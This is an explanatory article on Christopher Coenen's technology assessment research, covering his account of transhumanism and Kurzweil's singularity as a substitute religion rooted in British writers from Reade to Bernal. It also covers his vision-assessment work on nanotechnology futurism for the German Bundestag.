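# Christopher Coenen on singularity thinking and AI futurism as subjects for technology assessment

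## Who Christopher Coenen is and what he studies

Christopher Coenen is a German political scientist who studies how people imagine the future of technology and how those ideas affect politics and research today. He works at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Much of his writing concerns transhumanism, a worldview and movement whose adherents want to use science and technology to radically transform the human body, mind and civilisation. He also writes about the expectations that go with it, such as superintelligent machines and minds that live on in computers. He asks where such predictions come from, who believes them, and what happens when scientists, companies and ministries act on them. Most of his published arguments date from 2004 to 2022, and many focus on nanotechnology and the alteration of human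 bodies, with AI in the background.

### Career

Coenen studied political science at Heidelberg and at the Free University of Berlin, according to KIT's *Dipl.-Pol. Christopher Coenen*. He joined ITAS in 2002. Until 2009 he also worked for the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) in Berlin, through which ITAS advises parliament. Many of his early subjects were unrelated to the far future. The publication list on his ITAS staff page, *Dipl.-Pol. Christopher Coenen*, includes work on online commerce, arms control in space, the internet in African development and electronic petitions to parliament.

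He now heads the institute's research group on health and the technisation of life, meaning the spread of technology into bodies and everyday living. Since 2013 he has also been editor-in-chief of *NanoEthics*, a journal on new and emerging technologies. According to *Christopher Coenen*, a short biography from ZKM, the Karlsruhe centre for art and media, he has advised the Bundestag and the European Parliament several times since the 2000s. He criticises far-reaching visions of technology, but much of his work concerns devices that exist or that engineers are trying to build now. His current projects deal with quantum technologies, assistive robots for older people and AI for image-guided medical diagnosis, and in 2025 he co-wrote an article in *Nature Medicine* on neural implants that are no longer supported.

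### What technology assessment does

Technology assessment (TA) is interdisciplinary research that advises parliaments and the public on the possible consequences of technologies. In 1976 the American policy analyst Joe Coates formally defined it as the study of what may happen to society when someone introduces, extends or modifies a technology, with special attention to effects that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". His definition is reproduced in *Technology Assessment*, an overview from the International Association for Impact Assessment. European practitioners later gave more weight to public debate. *Identity shaping challenges of advising parliaments and society*, by Hahn, Merz and Scherz, cites a joint European project of 2002 and 2003 whose members defined TA as a scientific, interactive and communicative process that aims to help the public and politicians form opinions on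 the social side of science and technology.

Technology assessment grew out of visible damage caused by technology. By the 1960s the risks of pesticides to people and the environment had become a public issue, and politicians wanted reliable knowledge of a technology's harms to weigh against its promised benefits. *Assessing Technological Innovations* (2022) describes how this demand led the US Congress to launch the Office of Technology Assessment, the first institution of its kind, in 1972. European parliaments took up the idea from the 1980s, and the European Parliament started its own body, Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), in 1987. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of such offices in Europe, legislators want independent and accessible information on the opportunities, risks and ethical implications of new developments.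 Armin Grunwald, who directed ITAS when Coenen began to work on nanotechnology, writes in *Science Advice to Parliaments* (2026) that in his experience the German office works because it keeps the scientific mandate clearly separate from the political one.

These origins explain why assessors traditionally studied technologies rather than stories about the future. TA has always looked ahead, but it began with a particular technology and worked out its likely effects. A laboratory can measure pesticide residues, for example, and a parliament can restrict the pesticide's use. With a prophecy of machine superintelligence, there is nothing to measure and nothing obvious to regulate, and an adviser who discusses it at length may look credulous to politicians. Grunwald, in *Technology assessment meets anthropology*, still describes TA as a "sober investigation" of the consequences of today's technological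 advances. He adds that over the past two decades, debates on human enhancement, gene editing and AI have gradually drawn it towards the question of what it means to be human.

In *Transhumanism in Emerging Technoscience as a Challenge for the Humanities*, Coenen (2014) writes that around the year 2000, the rise of nanotechnology first led technology assessors to look closely at the ideological content of what scientists and science managers themselves were promising. Assessors had long criticised hidden value judgements in science, he recalls, but usually as a minor part of studies about vested interests. Governments were already funding nanotechnology while many of its advertised products did not exist, so the promises were among the few things an assessor could examine. Vision assessment, the branch of technology assessment that examines such promises, studies images of the future for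 their content, assumptions and present effects.

### The visions themselves

Transhumanism, the broadest of the ideas Coenen studies, is both a worldview and a small organised movement. Coenen (2017), in *Transhumanism*, traces the movement to parts of American society in the 1970s and 1980s. A manifesto from one of its organisations in the early 2000s listed the conditions it hoped to redesign, among them ageing, the limits of human and artificial intellects, suffering and the confinement of the species to Earth. The worldview is older and much more widespread. Coenen (2014), in *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, argues that significant parts of the technoscientific elite hold it, including people who belong to no transhumanist group, and that science fiction has carried it into popular culture. Coenen also warns against seeing transhumanists everywhere, because some people who put implants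 into their own bodies have never heard of the transhumanist worldview or reject it.

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea, and Coenen usually has his version in mind. Kurzweil observes that the computing power a given sum of money buys has grown exponentially for decades. He expects that growth to continue and to drive progress in other technologies, above all the study of the brain and the engineering of very small machines. In his view, once computers match human thinking, they can help design their successors, which speeds up the next advance.

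In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and cannot tell the machine from a person. He takes a valid pass to mean human-level intelligence. He set the singularity for 2045, when he estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The sixteen years between them matter because he expects people to merge with the machines, so that human intelligence grows along with artificial intelligence instead of being left behind. Kjøsen, a critic of transhumanism's ties to capitalism, points out that Kurzweil foresees the transformation of every aspect of life, even death, but still sees a need for business models.

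Singularitarianism is the belief that the singularity is coming and that people should prepare for it or help to bring it about. Someone who finds Kurzweil's dates plausible but draws no conclusion from them is not a singularitarian, nor is someone who thinks the event likely and wants to prevent it. Kurzweil calls himself a singularitarian and uses the term in a fairly mild sense, for a person who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

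Coenen has written a little about the forecast itself. In *Technologies and visions of the blurring of boundaries between humans and machines*, a report for the Bundestag, Kehl and Coenen (2016) judged that an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement on which many singularity scenarios rest, was unlikely in the foreseeable future. They based this on the state of the technology in 2016, and AI has advanced so far since then that their judgement is now mainly of historical interest. Very little else in Coenen's work depends on it.

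Mind uploading is the imagined transfer of a person's mind to a computer, and its supporters also speak of cybernetic immortality. A machine would first record the structure of a brain in enough detail to capture memory and personality, and a computer would then run the recorded pattern. Even if both steps worked, calling the result survival would assume that a person *is* such a pattern and that the original body is replaceable. Coenen objects to this assumption in particular because it reduces human beings to minds and minds to information. Uploading is a separate idea from the singularity, which is about the course of history rather than the fate of individuals, but Kurzweil joins the two. He expects the explosion of machine intelligence to give individuals the means to escape death.

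### From nanorobots to superintelligence

Coenen came to these ideas through nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Nanofuturismus* (2004) discussed the American engineer Eric Drexler, who had predicted tiny robots that would build things molecule by molecule and copy themselves. Coenen placed Drexler within a wider futurism shaped by Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, which he already called "quasi-religious". By 2009 his subject was human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond what healing requires. *Human Enhancement* (Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues, 2009), a study for the European Parliament, compared the visions with the actual technologies and found that most of the technologies under discussion were still therapeutic and often left their users well below normal function. His two essays of 2014 traced transhumanism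 back to British writers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In 2025 he lectured directly on the AI versions of these visions. The lectures ITAS lists include one on two imaginative paths to non-human superintelligence and another, given at a Singularity Research Institute in Shanghai, on the socialist roots of transhumanism and their relevance for the singularity.

The first of those lectures, in Shanghai in April 2025, shows that he distinguishes between visions of superintelligence. According to Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025), he traced Western ideas of superintelligence from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's satire to present-day transhumanism and urged caution about stories that set humans against machines. He described another path on which people learn from superintelligence, perhaps even merge with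 it, and come to understand themselves better. These are probably the two paths of his title. The second is close to what Kurzweil hopes for, which fits the serious interest in transhumanism found throughout Coenen's work. He finds Kurzweil's prose dull, but he admires the boldest of the early transhumanists and has spent two decades reading the whole tradition.

### His thesis

Coenen makes three main claims. The first is that the visions are much older than the computer industry that now promotes them. He finds most of their elements, including the end of death and the spread of intelligence through the universe, in British writing between 1872 and 1929. On his account, the visions did not originate in California or as a response to recent progress in AI.

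The second claim is that the visions offer the people who hold them answers to questions that religion used to answer, about death, human destiny and the end of history. Coenen calls a secular worldview that fills this role an "ersatzreligion", or substitute religion. He applies the term to part of the technical elite, not to everyone who works on advanced AI.

The third claim, that the visions already influence research and politics, matters most for technology assessment. Coenen points to a 2001 workshop, initiated by the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce, where participants seriously discussed uploading human minds. He also cites the chip maker Intel, which titled its 2008 annual developer forum "Countdown to the Singularity". These examples show that the ideas had reached influential institutions, but they are weaker evidence that the ideas changed what those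 institutions funded, which is harder to trace. Still, the claim can be true even if Kurzweil's dates are wrong, because a government can fund research based on a promise decades before anyone can check it.

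## Coenen's reading of the singularity as a substitute religion

Coenen's argument that the singularity is a substitute religion is mainly historical. In *Transhumanism and its Genesis*, he discusses four British writers who wanted science to deliver what Christianity had only promised, and he finds most of their hopes in Kurzweil too. He then asks what those hopes did for the people who held them, and why they have attracted both communists and Silicon Valley billionaires.

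### From Reade to Bernal

Winwood Reade (1838–1875) was a British explorer of Africa who was in contact with Charles Darwin. In 1872 he published *The Martyrdom of Man*, a history of the world that ends with predictions about the future. Darwin had written a year earlier that the human body still bears the indelible stamp of its lowly origin, and Reade thought science would remove that stamp. He expected people to acquire new bodies, abolish disease, invent immortality and settle other worlds, until humanity thought and felt as one and ruled the universe like a god. He admitted that he could not guess how science would do this. But Coenen treats the book as the blueprint for transhumanism, because it already combines contempt for the body, hope of immortality and hostility to Christianity. Reade also gave past suffering a purpose. He thought Nature used war, famine and slavery to bring about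 progress, and that they would disappear once they had served that purpose.

In a 1902 lecture at the Royal Institution in London, the novelist H. G. Wells, who admired Reade, gave the vision its central question of what comes after man. He found this question the most fascinating in the world. Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism, had designed a perfect and unchanging society because he could imagine nothing higher than human beings. Wells thought nobody born since *On the Origin of Species* had an excuse for such a limited view, because if humans had developed out of something else, they would also develop into something else.

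In *Daedalus*, a talk given in Cambridge in February 1923, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined ectogenesis, the growing of a foetus outside the womb. He saw no theoretical limit to material progress short of conscious control over every atom in the universe. But he mostly thought on an evolutionary timescale of many thousands of years. In *Geteilte Körperlichkeit und verteilte Körperlichkeit*, a published conversation with Gunkel and Stoff (2024), Coenen said that J. D. Bernal did not share this patience. Bernal, an Irish-born scientist who later did pioneering work in molecular biology, proposed that people should simply build their successors.

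### Bernal's sequence

Bernal set out his proposal in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), whose title names the three enemies of the soul in Christian teaching. It starts with an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck, or finds that his body has worn out, and has to give up either his body or his life. He gives up his body, because Bernal held that only the brain counts and that a brain with a proper supply of fresh blood is a living person.

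The surviving brain then gets a mechanical body. Engineers connect its nerves to electrical devices that give it new senses and carry out its actions. In *Kern des Transhumanismus*, an interview from the German media art centre Werkleitz, the unnamed speaker, almost certainly Coenen, says Bernal imagined this as a normal stage of life. People would spend 60 to 120 years in their biological bodies, with time for sex and poetry, then have the operation and begin humanity's serious work.

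Engineers who can wire a brain to a machine can also wire it to another brain, and individuals then begin to merge. Bernal expected "complex minds" in which some members would specialise in perception and others would maintain the whole. Single brains would still die, but the linked minds would be close to immortal. They could also alter their sense of time to see geological change as movement. Bernal called these linked minds angels. People who preferred the old life would stay on a utopian Earth, which he described as a "human zoo" because the transformed scientists in space would secretly control it.

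In the last steps Bernal imagines, the original, biological form of life dies out, except perhaps for a few specimens kept as curiosities, and manufactured life replaces it, keeping its spirit but none of its substance. Consciousness may then vanish. Humanity might become masses of atoms in space that communicate by radiation, "ultimately perhaps resolving itself entirely into light". Coenen calls the passage almost Gnostic, and the speaker in the Werkleitz interview adds that light is a powerful metaphor in many religions. Bernal expected progress to continue even after this, beyond anything he could imagine.

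### What returns in Kurzweil

Kurzweil shares many of these ideas. Like Bernal, he separates the mind from the body and merges people with their machines, although he puts the mind in a computer, while Bernal kept a brain in fluid. He also expects intelligence from Earth to saturate the universe, which revives Reade's idea of a godlike humanity and adds a technical explanation. Kurzweil has asked himself whether a new religion of this kind would have a God, and Coenen quotes his answer: "Not yet, but there will be." Kurzweil thinks the universe will wake up once intelligence has filled its matter and energy, and that this is as close to God as he can imagine.

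The match is weaker for the singularity itself. Coenen names three parts of today's transhumanism that the early writers lacked: cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), visions based on the digital revolution and, arguably, the futurism around nanotechnology. The second is a large exception, because Kurzweil's singularity depends on computers that help to design better computers, whereas Bernal's superior minds grow out of human brains. Coenen told Gunkel and Stoff that the ideology was largely complete by 1930 and that the rest was technical modernisation. That description fits mind uploading and the conquest of space better than it fits an intelligence explosion. Samuel Butler, with whom Coenen began his 2025 lecture on superintelligence, is a better precursor for the idea of machines that surpass people.

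Resemblance between ideas also does not prove that one came from the other. According to Tsinghua University's *Lecture 63 of the THU History and Philosophy of Science Lecture Series* (2024), Coenen told an audience in Beijing that current technological futurism derives mainly from Bernal. Yet he has written that most people had forgotten the British tradition by the late twentieth century, so he has to explain how it reached California. His main answer is science fiction, which Wells and Bernal influenced deeply. He also told Gunkel and Stoff about a personal link. At a Ciba Foundation symposium in the early 1960s, the elderly Haldane met younger geneticists, including the American Joshua Lederberg, who argued much as Bernal had that nobody needed to wait thousands of years for evolution. This is good evidence that the idea was circulating among leading scientists at the time, but the path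 from there to Kurzweil is less well documented.

### Three interpretations

Coenen offers three interpretations of why the vision took shape in Britain when it did. All three can be true together.

Coenen begins with human pride after Darwin. Geologists and astronomers had made human history look very short, and Darwin had placed human beings among the animals. Coenen compares the reaction to these findings with what Immanuel Kant called the sublime, the feeling people have when something vast or violent in nature overwhelms them but also makes them aware of a power in their own minds that nature cannot touch. Reade and Wells updated this feeling by claiming that human beings, though tiny and of humble origin, would one day take charge of evolution and fill the universe. Coenen calls this self-assertion, and he calls the emotion it produces the "technoscientific sublime", a mixture of awe,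 desire, fear and superiority directed at humanity's own technology. Fear is part of the appeal. Bernal wrote that his mechanical man must look "strange, monstrous and inhuman" to anyone who had not thought about him before.

The British Empire was another model. Francis Bacon wrote in the 1620s of enlarging "the bounds of human empire" through knowledge. Reade presented all earlier conquests, including British ones, as preparation for a human empire over nature, which would make political empires obsolete. Coenen calls this "an empire to end all empires". Wells wanted a world state run by reason and science. At the end of a 1936 film he scripted, a hero modelled on Bernal declares that humanity must choose between "all the universe or nothing". Wells also saw how such a state could go wrong. In *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), a peaceful and perfectly rational insect society operates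 on some of its young to turn them into slaves. Haldane and Bernal, who were communists, later removed the remaining racism from the project and spent years supporting science in colonies and former colonies.

Coenen's last interpretation concerns scientists' own interests. Haldane and Bernal campaigned for better funding and organisation of research, and they believed that the churches and the old ruling class stood in its way. A vision that offered immortality without God could weaken religion's hold on the elite and win the public over to science. Haldane openly called pictures of the future myths, said that myths influence the present, and thought the "mythologists" of his day should spread the idea that humanity would go on evolving. Coenen thinks the rebellious pose is less convincing now, because Haldane and Bernal were attacking people who held power in Britain, while today's transhumanists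 include some of the richest men in the world.

### One vision, opposed politics

Coenen concludes from this history that the same vision can serve British imperialism, communism and what he calls digital capitalism. He attributes this to its subject, the final destiny of the species. A vision of minds spreading among the stars leaves open who should own industry before then. An imperialist can treat the empire as the first stage, and a technology company can do the same with its products. For Bernal the first stage was a socialist world society. In a 2017 conference abstract, Coenen points out that most of the early thinkers openly promoted socialism. He argues that transhumanism still has collectivist foundations, even though its present supporters talk about individual choice, since the story they tell is about what humanity as a whole will become.

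Russia had a parallel movement, cosmism, whose followers expected science to fulfil all the promises of Christianity, including the resurrection of the dead. Coenen told Gunkel and Stoff that Leon Trotsky dismissed the cosmists as bourgeois mystics but, like them, wrote that people would free themselves from biology, after first freeing themselves from capital. Other scholars have also described this political variety. *Cosmos politanism*, an essay on transhumanist ideas of world order, traces socialist and liberal versions from the interwar years to the present.

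In *Marxist Transhumanism?*, Noonan (2021) objects that socialist transhumanism is incoherent. He argues that socialists want to end the suffering capitalism causes by changing institutions, while transhumanists want to leave organic life behind, which would make every political theory obsolete. This does not refute Coenen, because he is describing what people believed, and beliefs can be incoherent. The tension Noonan identifies is visible in Bernal, whose socialist utopia ends up as a zoo. Coenen notices the same imbalance between social and technical progress, and takes it as a sign that even these radical leftists were moved by metaphysical as well as political concerns.

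The political versions also differ in what they would do to people. In the Werkleitz interview, the speaker contrasts left-wing visions of the 1920s, in which humanity and its machines merge into one peaceful collective, with the right-wing ideal of the mechanised soldier, hardened for combat as an individual. He calls the two visions antagonistic. Imperialists, communists and entrepreneurs have thus shared a general idea of where humanity is heading but disagreed deeply about how people should live on the way.

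### Blumenberg's argument about progress

Some of the pioneers clearly used the vision in place of a religious faith. Coenen notes that Bernal had been an almost fanatical Catholic as a boy, and that Haldane seems to have treated the vision as a personal substitute religion all his life. Bernal wrote that even the least religious people cherish the idea of some superhuman event that will perfect or destroy the universe. He thought people had come to see this event as depending on their own actions.

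The evidence about today's technical elite is thinner. Coenen relies on statements by Kurzweil and a few well-known entrepreneurs, and on other scholars' readings of them, but offers no survey of what AI researchers believe. In a report on a 2013 symposium in Karlsruhe, Coenen and two co-authors describe a talk by John Evans, who found from data on twelve countries that faith in science as a source of meaning was growing strongly. This finding makes a substitute religion of science more plausible in general, but provides little evidence of how common one is among engineers.

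A deeper difficulty for this reading is that many transhumanists are openly atheist. Coenen rejects the easy reply that they are unknowingly religious because the modern belief in progress is only a disguised form of Christian salvation. He draws on Hans Blumenberg, the German philosopher who wrote *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966).

Blumenberg argued that the idea of progress came from experience with particular sciences and techniques, not from Christianity. People saw these improve and concluded that they could improve further, a claim limited to the fields where they had evidence for it. But Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an account of history as a whole, including how it would end. They still wanted such an account when they no longer accepted the Christian one, and they began to look to progress to provide it. They turned the limited claim into one about the whole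 of history and the future, for which nobody could have evidence. Blumenberg said that the idea was "overextended" and that in this form progress became a faith.

Coenen places transhumanism at the far end of this development. He can then accept that transhumanists who say they are atheists are atheists, and have not secretly kept any Christian doctrine. Their methods and beliefs about the world may be entirely secular, while they still expect technology to settle questions about death and destiny that religion used to settle. The argument also makes it harder to call an author's views religious, since a critic can no longer assume that all talk of progress is religious and has to show where that author goes beyond the evidence.

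Kurzweil makes both kinds of claim that Blumenberg distinguishes. The exponential growth in computing power per dollar is a measured trend in one field, so that claim is of the modest kind. The claim that the universe will wake up and become something like God is plainly of the other kind. The predictions in between are harder to classify, because a forecast about machine intelligence may begin as speculation and later become testable. Blumenberg's distinction therefore cannot show that the singularity will not happen, but it helps explain why some people want more from the forecast than a forecast can give.

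### The comparison with Gnosticism

Coenen thinks the religious tradition most similar in structure to singularity thinking is Gnosticism, a group of ancient teachings that saw the body and the world as prisons of the spirit. He considers it a closer match than the Christian and Jewish hopes for a messiah or a thousand-year kingdom, to which other writers have compared Kurzweil's prophecies.

The likeness starts with the wish to escape the body. Plato described the soul as a helpless prisoner in the body, and the Gnostics imagined in detail how the divine part of a person might get out. Mind uploading offers a technical way to do so. William Bainbridge, an American sociologist and science manager, compared the abandoned body to the broken shell of an eagle's egg. The Gnostics also saw Earth as a larger prison around the body, and transhumanists feel similarly confined by the planet.

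Both groups also think that the world is badly made. In one Gnostic account, a minor and malicious god created it. Transhumanists blame blind evolution, but they find being the product of an accident just as unacceptable. The two groups differ most over escape. The Gnostics hoped to return to a divine realm outside the world, whereas transhumanists want to stay in this universe and create everything again, this time with a purpose and good intentions. Coenen cites the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who observed that transhumanists thereby put humanity in the position of the Gnostic creator god while telling human beings that they are out of date.

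Coenen insists that transhumanism is modern. Its followers direct their hopes at this world and look for practical, technical ways to fulfil them. They also expect progress to continue for ever, without reaching a final state of rest or perfection. He calls transhumanists the Gnostics of our times only "in some sense", and he intends the comparison partly as praise. He borrows the tone from Jorge Luis Borges, who called the Gnostics desperate and admirable men.

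He also warns against using Gnosticism as a bogeyman, as he says some Catholics have done. The speaker in the Werkleitz interview makes a related complaint about Pope Benedict XVI, who in 2007 connected Bacon, the French revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks in a single history of godless attempts to defeat death. Coenen has good reason to be cautious. He argues that transhumanists exaggerate ideas about science, nature and the body that are widespread in Western thought, and a critic who treats transhumanists as an alien sect leaves those ideas unexamined. He seems to have returned to the problem in a contribution that ITAS lists with the date 23 March 2025. Its German title means "The Demonisation of Transgender and Transhumanism: On the Mechanisms of Participatory Conspiracy Culture".

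### The 2025 lectures

Coenen's other lectures that year applied this history to the present. The ITAS list includes two in Shanghai, on superintelligence and on the socialist roots of transhumanism, and one in Nanjing in November on how Western science came to dominate the world. The Nanjing lecture has Blumenberg's name in its title.

In May he lectured at Hong Kong Baptist University on TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made popular in 2023. Transhumanism, singularitarianism and cosmism are discussed above. Extropianism is an early branch of organised transhumanism that celebrates unlimited growth. Rationalism here means an internet-based community devoted to clearer reasoning and much concerned with AI. Effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral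 weight to the far future. Coenen (2025) writes in the lecture's abstract, *TESCREAL, Religion and the Question of Gnosticism*, that these ideologies have many similarities to religious longings and ways of thinking. He calls whether they contain Gnostic elements a question "of particular interest" but does not answer it there. His own criteria suggest that the answer will vary between the ideologies. Contempt for the body and the wish to leave Earth are easy to find among transhumanists and cosmists, but a person can be an effective altruist, for example by paying for malaria nets, without sharing either.

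Coenen was more openly political in Germany. re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Christopher Coenen* (2025), the announcement of a talk at a Berlin conference on digital society, presents TESCREAL as the set of ideas that unites today's oligarchs, with Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and JD Vance as its key figures. It connects their thinking with the dismantling of democracy and reports that Coenen considers revolutionary action all the more necessary. That connection is difficult to reconcile with his historical work unless he adds a further step. If communists and imperialists could share the transhumanist vision, then holding it cannot by itself explain why anyone would attack democratic institutions. Much of the explanation would have to come from Coenen's own account of digital capitalism, in which wealth and power determine how people use the vision.

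## Coenen's case for assessing visions of the future

Coenen's case for assessing visions grew out of advising the German parliament on nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when he and his colleagues at TAB had to decide what to do about predictions of self-copying robots and an end to death.

### The nanotechnology study

The Bundestag's research committee commissioned the study in October 2000, and TAB began work in 2001. Members expected great economic benefits from nanotechnology. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *TA-Projekt* (2004), the official print of the study, German public funding for nanotechnology rose from 150 million euros in 2001 to 200 million in 2002, more than half of all such funding in the European Union.

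Eric Drexler's ideas still dominated the public image of the field. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. They would turn common materials into goods without labour or ecological damage. Influenced by his mentor Marvin Minsky, Drexler imagined the assemblers as thinking machines. He expected medicine based on them to make lifespans indefinite from around 2040. He also warned that assemblers might escape control and copy themselves until they destroyed all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

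Coenen writes that until the end of the 1990s these ideas significantly influenced scientists and officials building up the field. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* that took the dangers seriously and called for an end to developing such technologies. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed replies for months. Researchers who depended on public goodwill now had good reason to keep their distance from Drexler, and they expelled him from their community. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley dismissed grey goo as an impossible, childish fantasy. Coenen calls this an "exorcism" and a case of boundary work, a sociological term for scientists' efforts to separate science from what they do not want to count as science.

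In 2002 the TAB team learned of an American initiative that complicated this picture. Two government agencies backed it, and it had begun with the government workshop of December 2001 where participants discussed uploading minds. The workshop's subject was NBIC convergence, the expected merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The science manager Mike Roco had started the initiative with William Bainbridge, the sociologist who compared the abandoned body to a broken eggshell. Key figures in it condemned Drexler while promoting ideas at least as bold as his. They thought fast, direct connections between brains and machines were possible within twenty years. By the end of the century, they thought, humanity might enjoy world peace and universal prosperity, and resemble a single distributed, interconnected brain. Bernal had imagined something very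 similar in 1929.

TAB's director, Herbert Paschen, decided to give the visions their own chapter and keep them out of the chapters on existing technology and its applications. Coenen admits that this was boundary work too. It separated Drexler's ideas from the passages on car tyres and solar cells, but it also gave the visions a good deal of room, about ten pages in the Deutscher Bundestag print. The chapter treats visions mainly as ideas with political and social effects and only occasionally discusses whether they could come true.

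This approach let the team compare Drexler's circle with respected officials. They quoted Phillip Bond, the under-secretary of commerce for technology, who had told the 2001 workshop that he usually tried to separate hype from hope. He had come to think the difference might not matter much in Washington, because both feed the passion behind policy. "It gets budgets passed," he said. The team called this a strategy of "hope and hype" and thought it risky. It could attract young scientists and keep politicians interested, but it could also raise expectations nobody could meet. It might even spread visions of disaster, since people who believe a technology can remake the world may also believe it can destroy it.

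Paschen, Coenen and colleagues (2003) made more conventional recommendations in *Nanotechnology*, the English summary of the study. They called for continued state funding, much more research on the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, and a review of existing law. They also wanted research on ethical and social questions, including the changing relationship between humans and machines, to begin at once. They were torn about the visions themselves. They thought a critical discussion of the horror scenarios would help public debate, even if it made the scenarios more popular at first. But they worried that it would also take people and money away from more urgent problems, a concern that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann later developed into a general objection.

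TAB's *Nanotechnologie* (2009) describes the study's reception as a success. All the parliamentary groups tabled motions that drew on the study, and in a debate in April 2007 the committee's chair, Ulla Burchardt, said that her side's motion had adopted every one of TAB's recommendations. The government launched an action plan, a public dialogue and safety research worth 7.6 million euros. This is TAB's account of its own influence, and the measures it lists do not deal with futurism. The only evidence of how the visions chapter was received is Coenen's recollection. He writes that politicians of all parties were more enthusiastic about nanotechnology than the study was, but often repeated its warnings about nanofuturism, and that several renowned scientists praised the discussion of visions. The chapter seems to have changed how some people talked about nanotechnology, but it is unknown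 whether it changed any decision.

### Why a reality check is not enough

Armin Grunwald had developed vision assessment shortly before, and the nanotechnology project became an early test of it. Frey, Dobroc and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Assessment*, summarise his approach as two stages. The assessor first analyses the meanings people attach to a future technology and the factual and moral assumptions behind them, then studies how people use the vision in political and public debate. Grunwald wanted to help people use such visions in a more informed and responsible way.

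Grunwald and his colleagues found that asking experts whether a vision was feasible, and dropping it if they said no, was inadequate for nanotechnology because many of the visions were too vague and too remote to check. Feasibility was also a poor guide to influence. The idea of self-copying nanorobots affected scientific, economic and political debate even though many people who discussed it did not take it literally. Because the idea was ambiguous, investors, officials and critics could each read their own concerns into it and argue with one another about the opportunities and risks. According to Frey and colleagues, those arguments influenced funding, investment and public acceptance.

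Coenen also uses human enhancement to argue for starting from the vision. He argues that, strictly speaking, there are no enhancement technologies, because any technology that helps to raise human performance can count as one. The same drug or implant may be discussed as an ordinary treatment or as a step towards a new species. An assessor who begins with a list of devices will therefore miss the idea that unites the subject, a view of what future people and societies should be like.

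### A vision assessment, step by step

*Technikfolgenabschätzung von soziotechnischen Zukünften* (Lösch, Böhle and colleagues, 2016), a discussion paper to which Coenen and Grunwald both contributed, developed the approach further. It distinguishes "society in the futures", the present interests, wishes and power relations that a vision expresses, from "futures in society", the effects a vision has when people use it. Combined with Grunwald's account, this distinction gives roughly five steps. Mind uploading can illustrate them, although Coenen and his colleagues have not published this illustration.

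The assessor first establishes what the vision claims. "Mind uploading" covers several different proposals. The nanotechnology study describes a version in which tiny robots take a brain apart atom by atom and build an identical one, and another in which a computer network stores a person's consciousness or memories. Bainbridge goes furthest, suggesting that people may one day see biological life as a long childhood before "real life" in cyberspace. A finding about one proposal may not apply to the others.

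The assessor next examines the assumptions. Some are factual and can be checked against current research. Participants in the 2001 workshop, for example, thought that scientists might reverse-engineer the brain within two decades, but no one had done so by 2021. Such checks need regular updating, as Kehl and Coenen's outdated 2016 judgement on the intelligence explosion shows. Other assumptions are about values, which experiments cannot settle. Uploading is attractive only to someone who thinks that a person could survive as a pattern of information and that life without a body would be worth having.

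The assessor then asks who promotes the vision and what it expresses about their situation. Supporters of uploading have included a science manager with influence on American research policy, a well-known inventor and Dmitry Itskov, a Russian multimillionaire whose 2045 Initiative aims to move human personalities into non-biological carriers. Their motives may differ. Lösch and colleagues add that promoters may be unaware of some of the wishes and fears in their own visions, and that a vision can lose most of its connection to its inventors' intentions as it circulates. The high value placed on thinking in uploading, and the low value placed on the body, may therefore reveal attitudes common well beyond this small group.

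The fourth step is to find out what effects the vision has now, which takes fieldwork as well as reading. Frey and colleagues report that in trials of smart electricity grids, a shared vision served as a point of reference that allowed people with very different skills to experiment together. An assessor of uploading would look for similar effects in laboratories and funding agencies. For example, the assessor could learn from a grant committee's records, but not from a speech about immortality, whether the committee approved a brain-scanning project because of its long-term promise or would have funded it anyway as medical research.

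Finally, the findings go back into public debate. A parliament could learn from a report on uploading which brain research has medical value even if no one ever uploads a mind, and where an application relies on the promise of uploading. The report could also set out other ways to spend the money, such as care for people with dementia. Publishing such a report changes the debate it describes. Frey and Schneider point out in *Transformatives Vision Assessment* that even a purely analytical study draws attention to some visions and away from others. They conclude that assessors should state their own values openly. This is honest, but a sober official report on mind uploading may still persuade readers to take the idea more seriously.

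### The evidence of influence

Coenen's strongest evidence concerns state programmes. Officials chose the subject of the NBIC initiative and organised its workshop in the name of public agencies, so the initiative was itself a decision. Bond's remarks show that at least one senior official knowingly used exaggerated promises to win money. The case is weaker for specifically transhumanist ideas. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton launched in 2000, spent considerable sums on long-term goals, but those it advertised included stronger materials, cleaner water and earlier detection of cancer, which were ambitious but did not depend on transhumanism. The evidence shows that visions in general helped to secure funding and that transhumanist ones got onto an official agenda. It does not identify research that the state would otherwise have left unfunded.

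The initiative also influenced its critics by setting off a wide debate about human enhancement among academics and policy advisers and giving assessors a new subject. Nanowerk's *The debate about converging technologies* (2008) introduces a 266-page report that Coenen wrote for TAB on the policies of the United States, the European Union, Germany and other countries. Here the vision clearly influenced a decision, since a parliament's advisers spent time and money examining it.

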